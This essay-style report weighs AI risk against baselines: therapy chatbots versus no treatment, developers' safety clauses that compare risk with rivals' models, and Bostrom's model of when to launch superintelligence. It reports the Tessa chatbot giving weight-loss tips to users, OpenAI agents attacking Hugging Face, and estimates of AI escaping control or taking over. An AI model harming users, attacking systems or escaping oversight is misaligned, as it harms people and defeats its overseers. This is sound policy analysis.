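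If a chatbot replaces therapy for some users, its average benefit can hide their loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot lowers a person's depression score by three points and a therapist lowers it by eight. Of 100 chatbot users, 80 would otherwise have had no help and 20 would have seen a therapist. The 80 improve by a total of 240 points, while the 20 miss out on 100 points of improvement, so the chatbot does good overall. It would do net harm only if more than 37 of the 100 would otherwise have seen a therapist. But the 20 are still worse off than they would have been with a therapist, and they may include the most seriously ill, who have the most to lose. A chatbot that refers such people to a clinician would avoid much of the loss.

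A chatbot can also contribute to the lack of treatment that is used to justify it. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, decided to close its helpline, which had served almost 70,000 people and families the year before, but to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa. In a trial with 700 women, worries about weight and body shape had fallen more among those who used Tessa than among those on a waiting list. The charity said that Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline, and that it was closing the line because of legal risks and the growing number of callers in crisis. But after the closure, callers would have had Tessa and no helpline. Days before the line was due to close, the charity took Tessa offline after users reported that it was giving them weight-loss tips, which are dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

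Tessa's trial was a fair test of whether women at risk were better off with the chatbot than without it, but it didn't compare Tessa with a person on the telephone. A charity or health service that replaces a service with a chatbot can't defend the chatbot as better than nothing, because it removed the other option itself. Nor can a government that could train more therapists but prefers to buy software. The defence is sound if there isn't enough money for human support, but officials have to show this with evidence other than a trial of the chatbot.

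### What regulators have decided

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software whose maker intends it to treat an illness. In November 2025, it asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about therapy chatbots. The agency had not authorised any generative AI product for mental health at that point. The panel considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then versions sold without a prescription or used to treat children. The advisers accepted that chatbots might reach people who get no care, but wanted human oversight and a plan for emergencies. They were warier of the versions without a prescription and for children. Their advice doesn't bind the agency. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, also testified at the meeting. Therabot was still in testing in July 2026, according to Dartmouth.

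The FDA's powers over a product depend on what its maker says it is for, so a company that sells a chatbot for "wellness" or general use can mostly avoid review. As a result, the makers of the most carefully tested products face the most regulatory work. Woebot, one of the oldest therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025, while ChatGPT remained available to its users. Woebot's founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation.

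Some American states have gone further than the FDA. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there may still use AI for paperwork and, with a patient's consent, for some other support. Nevada forbade companies to claim that their AI can provide mental health care. Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they aren't human and restricted what companies may do with users' data. New York and California required companies that run companion chatbots, which people use for friendship and emotional support, to adopt procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

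Illinois in effect rejects the argument that AI therapy is justified if it works better than no treatment, because a company can't sell unsupervised AI therapy there however well it does against a waiting list. The ban protects people who would otherwise see a clinician, but it takes an option away from those who would otherwise see nobody. It also can't stop anyone from telling a general-purpose chatbot about their depression, so it may steer some people towards products with less supervision. The rules in New York and California seem better aimed at the worst harm, since they apply to chatbots that people already use for comfort, whether or not anyone calls that therapy.

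A defender of the Illinois ban can reply that the state has other ways to help people who have no therapist. Someone who boycotts a sweatshop usually can't offer its workers better jobs, but a legislature that bans AI therapy can pay for more therapists. If it doesn't, some of the people it means to protect will have neither a therapist nor a chatbot.

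## AI developers that measure risk against their competitors

An AI developer can compare a new model with having no AI at all, as makers of therapy chatbots compare their products with no treatment, or with a model that a rival has already released. If the rival's model will help someone make a biological weapon, a second model that gives the same help may seem to add little harm. Several leading developers have built the comparison with rivals into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the developer would then need.

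### From web search to rival models

"Marginal risk" became a common term in AI policy during a dispute about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer of such a model can't see how people use it or take it back. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, criticizes much of the research on the dangers of these models for not comparing them with existing alternatives. A model's ability to describe how to grow a pathogen adds little risk if a search engine finds the same description in seconds. The paper proposes measuring how much open models add to the risk of misuse beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search.

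OpenAI published a test of this kind in January 2024. Its researchers gave 50 biologists and 50 students tasks related to making a biological weapon. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

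Hansson's objection to comparisons with lightning doesn't apply here, because a would-be attacker can choose between a search engine and a chatbot. By the same reasoning, other chatbots belong in the comparison once they are widely available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats an open model's added risk as minimal if the model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also warns that a comparison on the day of release doesn't establish how much harm will follow, since people can later retrain an open model in ways that weaken its safeguards.

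### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen named the two comparisons in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline also includes the most dangerous models already available.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a terrorist group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a working weapon with 2023 technology. The models now on the market raise that chance to 5 in 1,000, and a new model would raise it to 6 in 1,000. The new model's marginal risk is 5 in 1,000 against the pre-AI baseline and 1 in 1,000 against the post-AI baseline. Both figures are correct. The smaller one is the increase from this release alone, and the larger one also includes the 4 in 1,000 that existing models have already added.

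Alaga and Chen found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is also unclear whether a company's baseline includes its own earlier models or only those of its competitors. If the baseline includes the company's own models, last year's release makes this year's look safer. The paper also recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks.

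For crimes that people already commit without AI, researchers can estimate a pre-AI baseline from historical records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this by estimating each step of a scenario first without language models and then with them. But loss of control, in which an AI system escapes the direction of the people responsible for it, can't happen without AI, so its marginal risk against a pre-AI baseline equals its absolute risk. Against a post-AI baseline, the marginal risk can still look small if other companies have built similar systems.

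The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues that measuring risk against a fixed historical baseline could handicap a careful company while less careful ones carry on, and that it ignores changes in the world. The Forum also acknowledges that an updated baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one.

### What six companies allowed

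By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, found that at least six of them considered risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly:

| Company | What its framework allowed in October 2025 |
|---|---|
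| Anthropic | Lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Adjusting its safeguards if a rival's highly capable model lacked comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Adjusting security levels if similar public models had weaker security |
| Meta | Calling a model's risk critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" |
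| Microsoft | Considering how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considering how much help a model gives beyond existing tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treated a rival's lax protections as a possible reason to relax their own. Meta instead put the comparison into its definition of critical risk. Oddly, if two companies each release a model that would enable the same terrorist attack, neither model meets that definition, because attackers without one could use the other. Either model would meet it if it were the only one released.

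Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's clause as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model once a rival had released a similar one. The clause requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that its own change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. These conditions prevent OpenAI from being less careful than the least careful developer, but that developer's safeguards still determine the minimum OpenAI must meet.

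### What a company has to know about its rival

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to lower its safeguards on these grounds must establish three things:

1. The rival's model has passed the relevant danger threshold.
2. The rival's model lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Lowering the company's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies struggle to determine whether even their own models have dangerous capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have only public test results and press releases, which can exaggerate what the model can do. The rival's safeguards are even harder to judge. For instance, an outsider testing the model might not notice that the rival monitors accounts and bans suspicious users.

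Mistakes about a rival's abilities or safeguards are especially dangerous when they favour the company. If it overestimates how capable the rival's model is, or underestimates how well the rival protects it, lowering its own safeguards will look harmless. The company also has a financial incentive to reach that conclusion, because lowering safeguards saves money. Even an unbiased company would need to be very sure of each of the three steps in the argument. If it is 80 per cent confident of each, and the steps are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 51 per cent.

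Open-weight models make the first two steps much easier, since anyone can download and test them. They also provide the best case for relaxing one safeguard, protection against theft, because spending heavily to stop spies from stealing a model achieves little if they can download an equally capable one for free. Williams and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit companies to compare security risks with those of open models.

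### The policies in 2026

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did, although the clause in the table already gave it a way out. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't, but it has adopted some commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too.

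Anthropic calls the argument that its systems pose relatively less risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems" a "marginal risk analysis". If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its policy requires it to explain publicly how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the risk report needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who select some of the board's members, as well as approval from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

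Anthropic also promises to estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the industry's total. A footnote about new chemical and biological weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. The company can therefore judge whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with an earlier baseline like this one, and consider its competitors' models when deciding whether to proceed.

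Anthropic can now report a high risk without automatically having to stop, which could make its reports more honest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* relays the argument that the old policy created a perverse incentive, because admitting that a model had passed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic (2026) says that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. But if it carries on, reporting the risk makes no one safer unless regulators, customers or its own board act on the report.

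OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025, when the company added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, and called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. The revision could keep, tighten or drop the clause about rivals.

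OpenAI has held back models because they didn't meet its own standards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes pausing internal training and delaying models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needs more time. This shows that a leading developer can accept some delay without first getting every competitor to do the same. OpenAI could still use the clause, which applies only if a rival has a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection.

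### What ineffective safeguards cost

Safeguards can impose a heavy burden, and much of it falls on honest users. A filter that stops a terrorist from asking about a virus may also stop a vaccine researcher. If the terrorist can use another company's model, the filter may prevent no attacks while getting in the researcher's way. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, but the researcher first has to get the exemption. Monitoring also uses computing power, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

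This is a better argument than the salesman's claim that a family should accept a leaking heater because it leaks less than their stove. The company claims that removing the safeguard would cause little or no extra harm, because dangerous users already have what they want. If that is true, the safeguard only wastes money and makes the model less useful, and the company has good reason to remove it.

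Another worry is that strict safeguards could drive customers to a rival with weak ones. Each customer who leaves would face more risk than before. A company that cares about total harm has to consider this, just as a robotaxi company has to consider how people would otherwise travel. But both arguments depend on who uses each model and for what.

### When more users mean more harm

Suppose that a chatbot with weak safeguards seriously harms 10 users in a million each year, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice, while one with strong safeguards harms one in a million. A careful company has 100 million users. Its careless rival has 20 million. The yearly harm is as follows:

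| What the careful company does | Users harmed by its model | Users harmed by the rival's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its safeguards | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Keeps them and loses half its users to the rival | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Lowers its safeguards to the rival's level | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

With lower safeguards, the company's model would be no more dangerous per user than one already on the market, but the total harm would quadruple. The rival's users don't protect anyone else from bad advice. Even if half of the company's users left because of its safeguards, keeping the safeguards would still lead to much less harm than lowering them. At these rates, the two policies would lead to the same harm only if every user left.

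Deliberate misuse is different because one person can do enormous damage with whichever model is easiest to misuse. If all attackers already use the careless rival's model, lowering safeguards on another model may change very little. But Williams and colleagues doubt that this condition will usually hold. Attackers may not know what the rival's model can do, or may find it hard to switch, particularly from a website chatbot to an open-weight model they must run themselves. Some will try only the most famous chatbot and give up if it refuses.

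Attackers can also combine models. Suppose an attack requires two steps, and an unprotected model gives an attacker a 50 per cent chance of completing the first and a 10 per cent chance of completing the second, or 5 per cent overall. A second model has the opposite strengths, but its safeguards block both requests. If its developer removes the safeguards, the second model alone would also give an attacker a 5 per cent chance, but an attacker who uses each model for the step it does best would have a 25 per cent chance. The developer could truthfully say that its model was no more dangerous than its rival's, even though removing the safeguards made the attack five times as likely to succeed.

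A rival's risky system is even less of an excuse when the risk is loss of control. If one system has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control and another has an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 per cent. The second system may add less risk if both have the same hidden flaw, because they would tend to fail together. But two escaped systems could do more damage than one.

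### Ten small increases

Baseline drift is the growth of total risk when companies compare each new product with the last one rather than with a fixed point. The total can grow large even when each company correctly judges that its own model adds little. Suppose a standard lets each new model carry 10 per cent more risk than the last one. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times the original level (1.1 to the tenth power). Every release met the standard, but a single model that went straight to that level would have failed it by a wide margin.

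*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, writes in an essay on marginal risk that a company can always make an increase look acceptable by taking smaller steps. Small steps by several companies can also add up. If ten companies each add 1 per cent to the risk in a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent.

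Whether a 2.6-fold increase matters depends on the original risk. If the chance of a catastrophe was one in ten billion, 2.6 in ten billion may still be acceptable, but an increase from 1 in 100 to 2.6 in 100 is alarming. If a company reports only the percentage increase in risk from its latest model, nobody can tell these situations apart.

The drifting post-AI baseline describes the world as it is, since a dangerous open-weight model from last year remains on people's computers. This is a good reason to use that baseline for predicting what the next release will change, but not a reason to stop counting the change since 2023. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify their baseline and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which requires someone to keep track of the total.

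### Small shares of a very large risk

Krueger's more basic complaint is that people don't normally accept this excuse for endangering others. If a laboratory were so careless that it had a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct wouldn't be acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. The second laboratory would also raise the chance of a pandemic within a year from about 11 per cent to about 21 per cent.

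Krueger originally suggested that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. A participant in the discussion of his essay showed that the marginal risk could be far smaller, using an example in which three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed determines what happens to the world, and its system has a 90 per cent chance of being catastrophic.

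| Number of developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

With two developers already at work, a third identical developer adds only 2.9 percentage points of risk. But each of the three can count itself as the third, so their marginal risks add up to less than 9 points, while together they create a risk of 89 points. If every developer used its marginal risk to decide whether to go ahead, their calculations would leave out most of the danger.

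Krueger accepted the correction and noted that his estimate is more accurate when the risks are small. If each of three developers had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would add almost 1 percentage point to a total risk of just under 3 per cent. Marginal risk therefore understates a developer's share most when catastrophe is already likely, which is also when an accurate warning matters most.

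Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect him, because otherwise each could escape responsibility by pointing to the others' negligence.

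The three-developer example also suggests a way out. Krueger noted in his reply to the participant that if one project alone carries such a huge risk, its developer probably has reason not to start it when nobody else is building one. Stopping would then be in each developer's own interest, as long as it could trust the others to stop. Anthropic's commitments to act if its competitors do the same are an attempt to arrange this, though they depend on the competitors proving what they are doing. The risk would also have to be obvious to all the developers, because one who thought the danger was 1 per cent and the profits enormous might still prefer to carry on alone.

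### "If we don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of beans. The next week, the bandits have moral qualms, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss caused by any one bandit, but the villagers all go hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a share of the harm, even if it is too small for anyone to notice. The same applies to a company whose release adds an undetectable amount to the risk of a catastrophe.

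His example doesn't settle cases where someone else will do the whole thing if you refuse. Glover discussed a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons and knows that another scientist would take it. He was wary of people who refuse only to keep their own hands clean, since someone else will make the weapons anyway. But he also thought that refusing often has further effects, including on what other people do.

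AI developers are rarely perfect replacements for each other. Suppose a company holds back a model with a dangerous ability, and a rival releases a model with the same ability six months later. Defenders would have six more months to repair vulnerable computer systems or stockpile vaccines. The rival's model might also serve fewer people or have better safeguards. The company's marginal contribution to risk is the difference between what would happen if it released its model and what would happen if it didn't. That difference could be large even if the rival is certain to release its own.

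The argument is also circular when competitors use it about each other, since each company carries on because it expects the other to. Unlike an employer who cites her own refusal to pay a fair wage, each company is predicting what somebody else will do. The predictions may be correct, but only because both companies act on them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the danger that each developer behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so. A single company that abandons its safeguards could then lead many others to do the same.

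Anthropic argues that if one developer paused for safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave Time a similar reason for dropping unilateral commitments, saying they made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer). On this view, a careful developer should keep competing because its withdrawal would make the world less safe, which is a stronger claim than that its withdrawal would change nothing.

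A careful developer can reduce the total risk by taking part, even if its own system is extremely dangerous. In the example of the three developers, suppose the third is more careful and its system would have a 70 per cent chance of being catastrophic rather than 90. If any of the three succeeds, it has a one in three chance of being first. The total risk is then 82.7 per cent, compared with 86.4 if it stays out.

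This improvement can disappear, however, if competition from the third developer makes the other two hurry. If the chance of catastrophe from each of their systems rises from 90 to 96 per cent, the total comes to 86.6 per cent, and the third developer's participation has made things slightly worse. If the third developer shares safety research that makes the other systems safer, the benefit grows. The argument depends on which effect is larger, and Anthropic's policy doesn't include a measurement of either. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and others race ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

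The same calculation would favour a third developer whose own system had an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone, since joining would still reduce the total slightly. That gives the developer a reason to join if its only alternative is staying out, but it doesn't make an 80 per cent chance of human extinction acceptable. The developers and governments could agree to stop all three projects, which no company could do alone. A company that justifies its work by the lack of such an agreement should also try to bring one about. Anthropic's duty to report its efforts to encourage regulation at least reflects this, although a company can report such efforts without achieving anything.

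### The French railway rule

Comparisons with existing products are normal in other industries. European transport regulation uses a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"), which requires a new railway system to be no more dangerous overall than the existing state of the art. Because the rule concerns overall danger, a new train might be slightly worse in a fire if it is much better in a collision. The rule can therefore allow risk to shift from some passengers to others, as a positive risk balance can for robotaxis.

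The main difference between GAMAB and the AI companies' clauses is that GAMAB requires a railway builder to match good existing practice, whereas the clauses let an AI developer compare itself with a rival that has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They did find similar reasoning in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add relatively little risk if several already work with the same virus. But that research is strictly regulated.

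GAMAB also prevents the drift that occurs when each new model may be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last. If no new system may be worse than the state of the art, the tenth is no riskier than the original. If each happens to be 10 per cent safer than the one before, which it only had to match, the tenth has about 35 per cent of the original risk. The rule doesn't limit the total number of accidents, though, because a country can build more railways.

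For familiar risks, an AI regulator could require a new model to be at least as well protected as the best comparable model already in use. This rule would be much harder to apply to a system that could escape human control or design weapons no one has made before, because there may be no older system with an acceptable record to match. The regulator would then have to decide directly how much risk is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this decision as part of the planning stage in established risk management, where an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risks. If a developer waits to see how careful its competitors are, it lets them set part of its criteria.

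## Superintelligence compared with ordinary human mortality

AI companies that compare themselves with their rivals mostly assume that somebody will build much more powerful systems. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because they expect it to kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that if nobody builds it, everyone now alive will die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

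Bostrom thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. Refusing to play Russian roulette is safe, but a patient with advanced heart disease who refuses a bypass operation may have only months to live. The operation could kill her today, but it could also give her many healthy years.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives people more expected years of life when

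(1 − *p*) × life expectancy after success > life expectancy without superintelligence

Bostrom estimates that without superintelligence, people would live another 40 years on average. He gets this by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy, about 73, and rounding down. If superintelligence is developed successfully, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant risk, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

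With these figures, launching now beats never launching as long as *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. At 97 per cent, everyone would almost certainly die at once, but the average would still be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years expected without a launch.

### Adding the option of waiting

This comparison leaves out the option of launching later, when the technology might be safer. Suppose a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, ten years of safety research would cut this to 5 per cent, and 1 per cent of people die each year in the meantime.

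| Choice | Chance of living until the launch | Chance that the launch succeeds | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | – | – | 40 |
| Launch now | 100% | 80% | 1,120 |
| Launch in ten years | 90% | 95% | about 1,200 |

Launching now is 28 times better than never launching, but worse than waiting. (The last figure leaves out the years people live while they wait, which would add about ten.)

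Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. In his basic timing model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than it reduces the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, so that the first year of waiting cuts it by two percentage points. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. Those people lose an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, a loss that also averages two points across the population. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, so the model recommends waiting only eight months.

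It recommends these waits in other cases:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year | Risk falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

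Launching early is often better when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The wait is also short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done. Long waits make sense when the risk is high and research is slow but still useful.

Some experts think the risk is that high. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. A takeover might not kill everyone, so this isn't quite Bostrom's *p*. But if we treat the two as equal and expect the risk to fall by 10 per cent a year, the best choice under Bostrom's model is to wait more than nine years.

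### How many people die while waiting

The rate of 2.5 per cent a year comes from dividing 1 by the 40 years of remaining life. It makes waiting look much worse than it does in my illustration. At that rate, about 22 per cent of people die in ten years, and the ten-year wait in the illustration yields only about 1,045 years. Launching at once would then be better than waiting ten years, though waiting about two years would be slightly better still.

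However, 2.5 per cent is far above the present death rate. By Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 1 per cent of the world's population. His model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die several decades from now. With a rate of 1 per cent, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year rises from eight months to more than eight years. (For waits of several decades, 1 per cent would be too low, because the people now alive will be older.)

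### What the fuller models recommend

One of the complications Bostrom adds is discounting, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. This lowers the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, the limit rises to about 72 per cent.

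Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so Bostrom makes each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before. With that adjustment, the same discount rate and the doubled quality of life, a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth of its current level each year justifies waiting 8.4 years. The launch would then still have about a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

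His main practical recommendation comes from a model in which safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. In one scenario, the system is ten years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, 25 per cent for another year and 5 per cent for five more years, and more slowly after that. If the risk today is 50 per cent, the best time to launch is 1.3 years after the system arrives. If developers could build the system sooner, they should skip the ten years of preparation and launch 1.3 years from now.

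Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But his assumptions largely determine how long the pause should be. Many of the recommended pauses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes safety progress slows down. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research would advance with a superintelligent system to study. If it didn't advance quickly at first, there would be much less reason to hurry to build one.

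Bostrom also considers the case where developers don't know how dangerous their system is but can test it. The best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom points out that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

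### From the model to policy

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive the work into secret military projects, or become permanent. He is more favourable to a leading developer using up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, although he thinks any such lead is now only a few months.

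Some readers have nevertheless taken *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as a call to speed up. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, titled his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he also mentioned the case for a late pause. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic predicted that people would quote it to support going faster, despite its disclaimer.

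The disclaimer matters because the paper recommends both moving quickly and pausing at the end. A government or company that used the paper to justify moving quickly, but couldn't or wouldn't pause, would be following only the more dangerous part of the recommendation.

### If the benefit is smaller

No one knows whether superintelligence could stop ageing, and several commenters called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. One thought that a figure of a million years would have made the model recommend an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. The formulas in Bostrom's appendix show otherwise:

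| Life expectancy after success | Highest risk at which launching now beats never | Best wait if the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 10.8 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 2.5 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 8 months |
| 1,000,000 years | 99.996% | 5 months |

Once the benefit is very large, making it larger hardly changes the best time to launch. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, a possibility Bostrom includes, it would be best to wait nearly 11 years.

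The benefit might also reach only some people. Bostrom notes that *p* can stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill, instead of the chance that it kills everyone. One commenter pointed out that if a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years, the average remaining lifespan would rise from 40 years to 42, so the launch would be justified under the simplest model. Almost nobody would accept this bargain, even without knowing who would survive, which shows that an average reveals little about whether a gamble is fair or sensible.

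A launch could also have results worse than death. Several commenters feared a future in which a few people control the AI and can do whatever they like to everyone else. Bostrom's model counts a failed launch as death and nothing worse. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance of success, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 5 per cent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years in misery as bad as success would be good. The expected value of launching is still 980 good years. Launching would still be better than never launching, but not if misery were about as likely as success.

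People might also gain long lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if ageing were about to slow by 90 per cent, people could wait 50 years for a safer launch, and fewer would die in that time than die in ten years at today's rate. He works out how long to wait if mortality is about to fall sharply, but one commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a fall is. Others suggested preserving people's brains until medicine could revive them. Bostrom replied that the technology may already be good enough, but hardly anyone uses it. He added that progress against ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

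### People who haven't been born

Humanity would continue through later generations if everyone now alive died of old age, but not if superintelligence killed everyone. Bostrom's paper deliberately leaves out this difference by taking a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An "impersonal" view also counts people who might exist in the future, and Bostrom's earlier work mostly took that view. In 2003 he showed that, in theory, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made human extinction less likely.

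When a Wired interviewer pressed him on the difference, he said he had "obviously been very concerned with that" but was asking a different question in this paper, according to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. He wrote online that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but he thinks it may be one part of a more complicated moral view and that working out what each part implies is useful. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

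That is a fair reason to study the view, but not to act on it alone. As a critic replied, people can care less about future generations than about themselves without being indifferent to human extinction. Another commenter added a modest concern for future generations to Bostrom's model by assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, this change moves the best launch date from eight months away to nearly 11 years away and reduces the chance of extinction at launch from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

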